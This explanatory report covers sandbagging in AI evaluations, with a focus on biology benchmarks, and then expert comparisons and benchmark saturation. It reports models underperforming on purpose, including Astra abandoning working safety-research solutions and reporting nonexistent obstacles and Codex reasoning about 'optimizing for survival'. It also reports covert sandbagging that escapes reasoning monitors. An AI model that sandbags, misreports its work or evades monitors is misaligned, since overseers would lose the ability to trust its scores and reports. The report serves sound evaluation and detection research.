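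A model might also score low because it was instructed to. This kind of sandbagging is the easiest to demonstrate, because researchers can ask the same questions with and without the instruction and compare the scores.

It is much harder to show that a model underperforms to serve its own goal, such as avoiding restrictions on its use. Researchers would have to establish that the model can answer the questions and that nobody told it to fail. They would also want to see its score fall when a high score has consequences and recover when it doesn't. Written reasoning in which the model plans to fail would be useful evidence, but a model may not write its plan down.

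### Models that fail when told to

Van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term "sandbagging" for language models in 2024, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The 2024 experiments used WMDP, the public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Some models were told to answer wrongly where a right answer might provide dangerous information, and they made more mistakes than under ordinary instructions. The researchers also trained models to underperform on WMDP. In both cases the models could keep up their scores on tests of general knowledge.

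Removing hazardous knowledge from a model is meant to produce the same pattern, so evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether a model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment in 2026 on GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, using 400 WMDP questions with three attempts at each. When the researchers told the models to underperform, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both, so the models must have missed nearly a fifth of the questions they would otherwise have got right. But 68.9% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, and someone who saw only that score would probably think the model was slightly weaker, not underperforming on purpose. If the danger threshold were 75%, the instruction would have moved both models from above it to below it.

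On a set of 50 software tasks, Astra sandbagged when told to, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. When both models were told to avoid detection on the WMDP questions, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if Astra tried to sandbag covertly.

OpenAI had asked for all of this behavior, so the experiment measures what Astra can do when told to sandbag. It does not estimate how often Astra would sandbag without being told to.

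### When a high score has consequences for the model

In 2024 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gave a model a reason to do badly on a test. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the prompt gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research. In one version, the model also learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. It did worse in that version and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

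Nobody had told the model to fail, but the prompt gave it the goal of doing mathematics research, which it could do only if it was deployed. Failing was the way to reach that goal, so a model that was only following its instructions might also have failed on purpose.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in later tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it could use for a long-term goal. It behaved deceptively less often than OpenAI's earlier o3. The goals in the prompt significantly affected how deceptively it behaved, which again makes it hard to separate the model's own aims from those the testers supplied.

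OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports what appears to be the closest thing on record to unprompted sandbagging on a biology test. Apollo found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no explicit goal. In some cases the model's reasoning described "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

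Apollo had designed this test to look for sandbagging, and the model had presumably read something that linked high scores to restrictions. That is a weaker prompt than an instruction to fail, but still a hint. No developer appears to have published a case of a model sandbagging on an ordinary biology benchmark, such as the VCT, when the prompt didn't mention the consequences of a high score.

OpenAI also doesn't say how often GPT-5.3-Codex sandbagged in Apollo's test, and the effect on a benchmark score depends on that rate. To lower its score from 65% to 55%, a model would have to miss about 15% of the questions it could have answered correctly. If it sandbagged on one question in a hundred, its score would hardly change.

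In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as its predecessor on two sets of troubleshooting questions. The scores show no sign of a sudden drop, though this would be less reassuring if both models had underperformed. OpenAI was already treating the model as "High" capability in biology, so a sandbagged score would not have removed any safeguards.

thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of researchers who noticed that, on AI safety tasks, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The researchers then built a coding test that described otherwise matched tasks either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capability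 work.

Here Astra underperformed without being told to, and the experiment had a proper comparison. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the behavior was strategic. He suggests a simpler explanation: the model treated the tasks as suspicious but underperformed instead of refusing openly.

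If he is right, the same could plausibly happen with dangerous biology, which models have been trained to treat with caution. A model might answer poorly where an earlier one would have refused, and the scorer would record a mistake. A model that lost the same proportion of its marks would fall from 64% to 40%. But OpenAI's test involved only coding, and nobody has reported a comparable experiment with biology questions.

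### Recognizing a test

Sandbagging is more useful to a model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Without this ability, the model would have to perform badly for its ordinary users too.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from an evaluation. By 2025, models could do this better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that recognizing a test in a transcript isn't the same as knowing that one is taking a test. They compare it to an image classifier that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones but doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

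Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a possible test. OpenAI published such counts with Astra in September 2026.

| Setting | Model | Share of runs that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
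| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

The coding figures are much lower, probably because OpenAI started from real employee requests and simulated only the last part of each task. Models suspected a test at a rate of 0.76% even in the original, unsimulated work. As a separate check on realism, OpenAI asked another model to pick the real run from a pair. It chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

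Apollo found little misbehavior in Astra but doesn't consider this substantial evidence that the model is well behaved, because Astra so often recognized the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses any awareness that it doesn't put into words. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted by thezvi, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Astra may be even harder to judge this way. AISI estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.6 minutes.

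Measures of awareness can also give conflicting results. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested more often than two recent predecessors did, but results from Petri, an automated testing tool, pointed the other way. Anthropic appears confident that the Petri result is wrong.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical about the earlier evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence on eight worrying properties. One was situational awareness, a broader idea that includes a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. They judged it "weakly implausible", partly because models may repeat facts about themselves memorized in training. That rating depends on how strictly the reviewers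 scored the studies, and it doesn't cover Astra or other 2026 models.

### Whether awareness lowers biology scores

Nobody appears to have shown that evaluation awareness changes a model's score on a biology test. A high rate of awareness wouldn't be enough to show it, because a model that recognizes an exam may still try to do well, as most students do. A capable model should easily recognize a virology question followed by ten true-or-false statements as an exam.

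OpenAI similarly distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model's work, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. To detect oversight gaming, OpenAI has another model read the reasoning and judge whether thoughts about oversight led to the behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that this can't establish cause and effect. It applied the method to tests involving cybersecurity and workplace tasks.

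Evidence from outside biology on whether awareness of being tested affects behavior is inconclusive. In the simulated coding work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, the difference was about 57%, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's better record, though unstated awareness might. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its cybersecurity tests were simulated, but couldn't tell how much this affected its behavior.

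SecureBio describes evaluation awareness and sandbagging as an increasingly relevant source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively resolved. After Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that results on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology got slightly worse, and worries about sandbagging, but says the worry comes more from a general concern than from the scores. Chance could explain a small drop, and so could refusals, since OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse.

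Uneven scores are not clear evidence of sandbagging either. GPT-6 Astra got 55.8% on the VCT, well above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, but only 41.4% on the version of ProtocolQA with written answers, where the threshold is 54%. A real weakness in spotting faulty steps, or an answer key that rejects some good answers, would explain the low ProtocolQA score at least as well as sandbagging would. All the models in OpenAI's February comparison had also scored below the median expert's 42% on that test, and a model trying to appear harmless would gain little by failing one test out of four.

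Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties, meaning no new signs that the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. This finding covers the model's behavior in general and doesn't measure how hard it tried on biology questions. Anthropic's search of Opus 4.6 transcripts for deliberate inaccuracy was more specific, but such a search works best when the transcript shows that the model knew the right answer.

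### The dispute over intent

Summerfield and colleagues think researchers have been too quick to read intentions into results like these. They compare the field to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. Several teams reported that chimpanzees and gorillas were combining signs into meaningful phrases. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove the same thing, then reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

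They make a similar objection to the 2024 WMDP experiments. The experimenters had instructed or trained the models to fail, so the results are what we would expect if models simply tend to follow instructions. A control group told to answer correctly doesn't resolve the objection, because following instructions explains its behavior too.

Apollo's deployment test is harder to dismiss in this way because the prompt never told the model to give wrong answers. But the prompt did contain a goal and a rule that conflicted with answering well. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing such conflicts with a harmless cover story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Wavering between desserts would not suggest scheming, so if models waver just as often when the conflict is about deployment, the deployment story adds no evidence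 of scheming.

The cases without an explicit goal are better evidence of a tendency, but they lack some of the details that this criticism calls for. GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning about survival is a striking anecdote, but a rate with a comparison condition would be stronger evidence. The study of Astra's safety work has both a rate and a comparison condition, but its researchers don't claim that the model had a strategy. Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for strategic deception as "weakly plausible", and they aren't sure whether the studies found goal-directed deception or models imitating patterns in response to artificial prompts.

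The usual reply is that evaluators need to worry about sandbagging even if no model has ever intended it. Using a low score to rule out dangerous capability assumes that a dangerous model would have scored higher. Once researchers have shown that a model can lower its biology score without an obvious trace, that assumption needs separate support. Apollo made a similar point when it said that GPT-5.3-Codex's skill at sabotage may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do something. The model's intentions are also irrelevant if a developer or a line in the prompt causes the low score.

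This reply is correct, but models' tendency to sandbag still matters. In the earlier hypothetical, failing a well-elicited test lowered the probability that a model was dangerous from 20% to about 2%. Suppose a dangerous model also has some chance of sandbagging, in which case it always fails. If that chance is 1%, a fail lowers the probability of danger to about 3%, so the test rules out danger nearly as well as before. If the chance is 10%, a fail lowers the probability only to about 7%.

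If a false all-clear is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a failing score no longer justifies release without extra safeguards once the chance of sandbagging exceeds about 5%. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to fail can't show whether the chance is above or below 5%. The tests that come closest to measuring that chance have mostly used invented situations, and no sandbagging rate was published for the one that included biology questions.

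## Tests that try to reveal sandbagging

Researchers have tried to reveal sandbagging by looking for telltale patterns in scores, using a little training to bring out hidden abilities, disturbing models' weights, and examining their reasoning and internal activity. Some of these methods only detect sandbagging, which gives evaluators reason to distrust a low score, while others remove it and so produce a better score to use.

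### Patterns in the scores

Psychologists sometimes test whether a patient is faking an impairment by asking questions with two possible answers. Someone who really can't answer will guess and get about half right, so a score far below half suggests that the patient recognizes the right answers and is avoiding them.

The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice tests of AI models. If a model guesses on *n* four-option questions, its expected score is 25%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*). For WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 20% is about four standard deviations below chance. A guesser would score that low less than once in 10,000 tests. On a 100-question test, the standard deviation is 4.3 points, so 20% is about one standard deviation below chance, and a guesser would score that low about one time in seven.

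Even a score far below chance doesn't prove that a model is avoiding answers it knows. The longest option is correct so often on WMDP that a model that knew no biology would score about 18% if it never chose that option.

A score at or above chance doesn't show whether a model is sandbagging. A model that could answer most of the questions correctly can hide that ability without scoring below chance, either by missing some questions and scoring 60% or by guessing at all of them and scoring 25%. The method also can't work on the VCT's multiple-response questions as SecureBio scores them, because guessing gets almost none of them right and a score can't fall much lower. Evaluators would have to mark each statement separately, since guessing would get about half of those right.

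Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on ten-option academic questions in four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, but mainly because it chose options E and F more often, regardless of their content. When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, the two that had mostly ignored the first instruction scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0%, so they were able to avoid right answers even though the instruction to underperform hadn't made them do it.

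In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the order of the answer options. Llama still chose E about half the time. It answered 72% of questions correctly when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. An evaluator could check whether answers cluster on one letter like this without access to the model's weights. But only one of the three models showed this pattern, and nobody knows how often an unusual prompt would cause it in a model that isn't sandbagging. A more capable model might also avoid right answers without favoring any letter.

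Another suspicious pattern is failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise by using many test-takers' results to estimate each question's difficulty, *b*, and its discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker with ability θ has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))) of passing the question. If *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 should pass a question of difficulty −2 about 95% of the time and a question of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. A model that often fails the easier questions and passes the harder ones doesn't fit any single level of ability.

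Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such patterns in results from up to 192 models. Their main sandbagging test measured refusals, not capability. They told models that an evaluation was under way and to be as cautious as possible, then checked whether the answers looked abnormal. They set the detection threshold so that the test would flag 10% of unaltered models.

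The alarm detected 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behavior on only one category of request, and 97% of the runs in which it changed its behavior only after a trigger phrase. It detected 35% of the runs in which the model changed its behavior throughout, because such a model can look like an ordinary model that is more or less capable. Comparing the model with its own earlier results detected 84% of these runs, but evaluators may have no earlier results for a new model.

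A 10% false alarm rate is also high if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbags and the test catches 90% of sandbagging models, only about 8% of the models it flags are sandbagging.

### Training on correct answers

If a model has an ability but isn't using it, a little training on correct answers may bring it out. Evaluators train the model on some worked examples from a test and score it on the remaining questions. A large gain after a few examples suggests that the ability was already there, because so few can't teach much biology. If the gain takes thousands of examples, the model may have learned something new.

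Researchers often test methods for revealing sandbagging on password-locked models, which do well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. They can measure the hidden ability with the password, then see how much of it a method recovers without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used such models for programming, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, among other tasks. When a task called for a long written answer, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. WMDP's answers are also single letters, so recovering hidden performance on it might take a similar number.

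The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained on answers from a weaker model, many of which were wrong, performance often stayed far below the hidden level no matter how many examples they used. Evaluators could have the same problem in biology if a model knows more than the people writing the examples.

Evaluators who can recognize good answers but can't write them can instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often worked too. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

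*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of drawing out password-locked abilities. Further training was generally more effective than prompting, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

Jang and colleagues' own study is one of the few to use biology questions. They trained a model to underperform on questions labeled as part of an evaluation and gave it a simulated search tool. They then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning, in a setup modeled on OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. The model became more accurate on unlabeled WMDP questions but less accurate on labeled ones, even though right answers earned a reward in both cases. Evaluators who saw only the labeled results would have concluded that the model had no more ability to recover.

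Training on correct examples worked much better. Ten training steps raised the model's accuracy on the labeled WMDP questions from 80% to 98%. Within 60 steps, it matched the original model's performance on text-only VCT questions. The examples were full records of a model searching for and finding the right answer, and evaluators may not have such records for a new test.

### A blind test of the methods

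In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind test led by AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd behaviours that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team tried to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe.

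The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models on up to 16 correct examples. The table gives the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Really sandbagging? | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
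|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on the hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three honest models and cleared Cedar, a sandbagger, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After the second phase it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about the other three. The team's stated percentages probably exaggerate how sure it was, because to win it had to give at least 90% to a model being a sandbagger.

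Yew was a copy of the small, honest model the blue team used for comparison, altered to look larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better and became suspicious when it didn't. Prompts also misled the team, because many of them raised honest models' scores as much as sandbaggers', even when the prompt had nothing to do with the task.

Training on a single correct example fully restored both sandbagging models' performance on the task the example came from. The blue team ran out of time before trying this with Oak on the hacking test. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain was ordinary improvement. Honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the blue team kept believing it was sandbagging.

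It also mattered which task the examples came from. Training on one test usually restored Cedar's performance on others, but training on other tests did not raise Oak's hacking score. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training in one subject often unlocked others, so whether the effect carries over may depend on how narrowly a model sandbags. An evaluator worried about dangerous biology would be safer using examples from that subject. Training the models not to refuse requests raised neither sandbagger's score, although it had worked in *The Elicitation Game* and another earlier study. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers often used training data closer to the test.

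They recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples of the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to detect it. This is sensible when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability. Evaluators would still want to know if a model had underperformed deliberately, since that would cast doubt on its other test results.

The game had only one blue team and too few models to give reliable error rates. The red team was also trying hard to win. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

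### Adding noise to the weights

Small random changes to a model's weights normally make it perform worse. But if the model is sandbagging, the changes may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before they do much damage to its knowledge, and its score may rise.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea by adding random numbers to a model's weights, starting with tiny ones and increasing their size in 100 steps. They did this five times with different random numbers. They then divided the best score from any altered version by the original score, and took a ratio well above 1 as the sign of sandbagging. Some of their results on WMDP are below.

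| Model | Ratio when trying | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, told to fail | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium, told to fail | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Phi-3-small, told to fail | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, told to fail | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |

Models that were not sandbagging also had ratios slightly above 1, probably because the best of about 500 altered versions scores well partly by chance. Across all the tests in the study, a simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished sandbagging from honest performance with about 96% accuracy.

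In another test, the researchers told Mistral Large to do its best, but it came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. It then solved 20 of 30 problems. Two of the altered versions solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the note's incentives in their reasoning.

The method did much worse on the models from the blind test. Taylor and colleagues got an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. A model that scored 50% would rise to about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second. The ratios varied so much from task to task that an evaluator could easily have confused the two kinds of task.

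Taylor and colleagues saw ratios of around 2 in models that were only told to sandbag, so underperformance that comes from training may be harder to disrupt. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues got their highest WMDP ratio from a password-locked model. Jang and colleagues, who also trained their models to underperform, found that moderate noise temporarily raised a programming score and gave a similar signal on WMDP. A rise in the score is therefore useful evidence of sandbagging, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

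Noise injection doesn't need correct examples, so evaluators can use it when nobody can write them. It does need access to the model's weights and hundreds of test runs. Those runs take little compute for multiple-choice questions but a lot for an agent that spends hours on each task.

### Reading reasoning and internal activity

When a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can have another AI model, called a monitor, read it for signs that the model plans to fail on purpose, but this works only if the model writes the plan down. Cacioli cites a 2025 study in which models sandbagged without the monitor noticing 16% to 36% of the time, and OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's sandbagged answers.

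Monitors can also report plans that don't exist. In the blind test, an AI tool flagged Baobab partly because its score was "almost exactly 50%", which the tool cited as evidence that the model was aiming for an unremarkable result. Jang and colleagues' monitor did better, reliably distinguishing their sandbagging models from smaller honest ones even from their final outputs alone. But their honest models didn't have odd habits designed to mislead the monitor.

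Asking a model whether it sandbags is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested ordinary models that didn't sandbag with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three other models never did.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behavior they have learned. With the add-on, the sandbagging models Cedar and Oak described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, though not what they were actually doing. Similar models that weren't sandbagging did so in 15.8%. The difference is encouraging, but an evaluator with one unfamiliar model would have to decide whether a rate of, say, 25% was high.

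Evaluators with access to a model's weights can also use a probe, a simple classifier run on the model's internal activity as it answers. The blue team trained its probes on activity recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character making true or false statements. It then applied them to the test answers and treated scores well above the model's usual level in ordinary conversation as a sign of deception.

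The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many tests, although reading its answers had not exposed it. But the blue team wasn't sure what the probes were measuring and gave them little weight. The probes also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options, which raised false suspicions about Baobab, and they didn't detect Oak's sandbagging. Maple looked deceptive when the team compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

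Some methods need to compare a model's activity when it is sandbagging with its activity when it isn't, but evaluators may have no example of honest activity. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, which partly restores the hidden ability, and use the resulting activity as the honest example. The comparison would be misleading if a model kept sandbagging after such an opening.

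### Models made to sandbag

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. Mistral Large is only a partial exception, because it was responding to a note the researchers had planted. Methods that work on these models may fail on a model that began sandbagging during its original training. In a small experiment with simple functions, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start needed two to four times as many correct examples as models locked afterward.

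*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a method may succeed only because the model is easy to unlock, so its success isn't evidence that the method is strong. Models made to sandbag could also be harder to catch than models that sandbag on their own. Taylor and colleagues note that their models didn't need to reason about when to fail, whereas a model that had to decide this for itself might reveal its plan.

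Little of the evidence involves biology. Tice and colleagues used WMDP, and Jang and colleagues used WMDP and text-only questions from the VCT. Both groups tested models much less capable than the ones developers now test. The blind test included some biology questions within GPQA Diamond but none on dangerous pathogens. Nobody appears to have run a comparable blind test on long biology tasks with tools, where correct examples are harder to write and each run costs more.

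This makes it hard to say how much these methods should reassure anyone. In the earlier hypothetical, a 10% chance that a dangerous model would sandbag left a 7% probability of danger after a failing score. If training on correct answers undid four out of five cases of sandbagging, which is an invented figure, that probability would drop to about 3%, low enough to justify release without extra safeguards under the same assumptions.

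## Expert comparisons and benchmarks that no longer separate models

Even when a model performs at its best, evaluators need something to compare its score with, and they usually choose human experts. The week the VCT came out, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reported that language models outperform virologists in their own areas of expertise. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* has since repeated the claim in a story about an open letter asking the US government to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. But the VCT compared models' answers to written questions with experts' answers, and involved no amateurs or coaching.

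### The conditions behind the expert scores

Fifty-seven virologists helped develop the VCT, and many of its questions came from niche problems in their own experiments. Experts then answered questions from their own subfields that they had not written or reviewed. They averaged 22.1%, and Ho and Berg note that they had internet access. According to Zhang and colleagues, who used the VCT and several similar tests in their 2026 study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource they found helpful except language models and colleagues.

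In the laboratory, a virologist whose cells keep dying can ask a colleague, look at the cells again, run a control experiment and spend a week on the problem. The score of 22.1% therefore measures what virologists can do alone at a desk in half an hour, and probably understates how often they would solve the same problem at work.

Many reports give percentiles instead of averages. According to AI Frontiers, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, OpenAI's o1 was in the 89th percentile, and o3 was in the 95th. SecureBio reports that in 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5 outscored every expert, so percentiles can't show further improvement.

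Experts often answered only some of the questions, so luck affects their individual scores. An expert who can answer 22% of such questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least five out of ten right, so among 40 such experts, about two would score 50% or more. On World Class Biology, the only expert who beat GPT-5.5 had answered two questions. When many experts answer only a few questions, it is therefore harder for a model to outscore all of them than to outscore the typical expert.

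### How a model can beat every expert with 52%

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT in April 2026, which was enough to beat every virologist because the writers chose questions that experts usually miss. If they had added another 322 questions that everyone could answer, GPT-5.5 would have scored 76% and the virologists 61%, with no change in anyone's ability.

All-or-nothing marking also widens the gap. If every question had seven independent true-or-false statements, a score of 22.1% would mean judging about 81% of the statements correctly, and a score of 52% would mean about 91%.

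A beginner who relied on GPT-5.5 for problems this hard would get a partly or wholly wrong answer about half the time, and might not know which answers were wrong. A good human adviser can admit uncertainty, but the VCT gives no credit for doing so. SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.5 sometimes expressed uncertainty too, with remarks such as "I don't want to guess". In another conversation it misread a paper and kept defending its conclusion until someone pointed out the mistake.

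AI Frontiers draws a much stronger conclusion from the expert comparison, that public models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude. The argument is that only a few hundred people come from top virology programs, whereas hundreds of millions could get the same skills from a chatbot. This assumes that a model passes its skill on to its users, which a comparison between models and experts can't test.

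The commentary's complaint about danger thresholds is more persuasive. It says some companies were beginning to set thresholds so high that virologists would score below them, even though virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm. With a 50% threshold on the VCT, for example, a model as knowledgeable as the average virologist tested would count as safe.

### VCT scores since late 2024

TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores, covers the earlier models in this table. The dates are release dates, except for GPT-5.5's, which is the date of SecureBio's test.

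| Model | Date | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% | TakeOverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |
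| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI |

The evaluators may have used different settings, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The best score in the table rose by nine points in the four months between o1 and o3, and by about 12 points in the next 17 months. Models may be improving more slowly at virology, or the questions they still miss may be much harder than the ones they already answer correctly. Some of those questions may also have faulty answer keys, which would keep any model from getting close to 100%.

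### Saturation

The VCT still has room for higher scores, but many older tests don't. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks.

In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology tests. By June 2025, when Ho and Berg compiled the results, models were close to full marks on most of them. Of the three question sets that developers used most, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, but the VCT was not. On WMDP, o1 had scored about 87%, compared with 60% for experts.

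Tests that require a model to do the work can saturate too. In SecureBio's results for ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task in every run, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on the task of designing DNA fragments.

A saturated test can show that two models have both reached a certain level of ability, but not which is more capable. Two models that score 97% could differ enormously on harder problems, and the missing 3% may come mostly from badly written questions.

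Saturation also leaves the size of the risk unknown. Ho and Berg consider it possible that the high scores can be taken at face value and that some amateurs were then gaining the ability to make biological weapons with AI, but they can't confirm this because the tests leave out so much of the real task.

Suppose again that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a test 95% of the time. If harmless models have improved and now also pass 95% of the time, the test can't help rule out danger, because the probability of danger stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails.

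### Which questions still carry information

Evaluators can measure how much each question still contributes with item response theory, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used to look for sandbagging. The theory places models and questions, or items, on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability *P* that a model of ability θ passes an item depends on the item's difficulty, *b*, and on its discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

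*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The amount an item contributes to the estimate of a model's ability is its information, *I*:

*I* = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

The product *P* × (1 − *P*) is greatest when *P* is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as *P* approaches 0 or 1. Evaluators learn very little from an item when they can already predict whether a model will pass it.

If an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and its difficulty matches the model's ability, *P* is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56. If the same item is three units too easy, *P* is about 0.989 and the information is about 0.024, or 1/23 as much.

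Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The standard error is about 0.13 with 100 well-matched items and about 0.64 with 100 items that are three units too easy, so the easy items would make it hard to tell apart two models one unit apart. Evaluators would need about 2,300 of the easy items to match the precision of the 100 well-matched ones.

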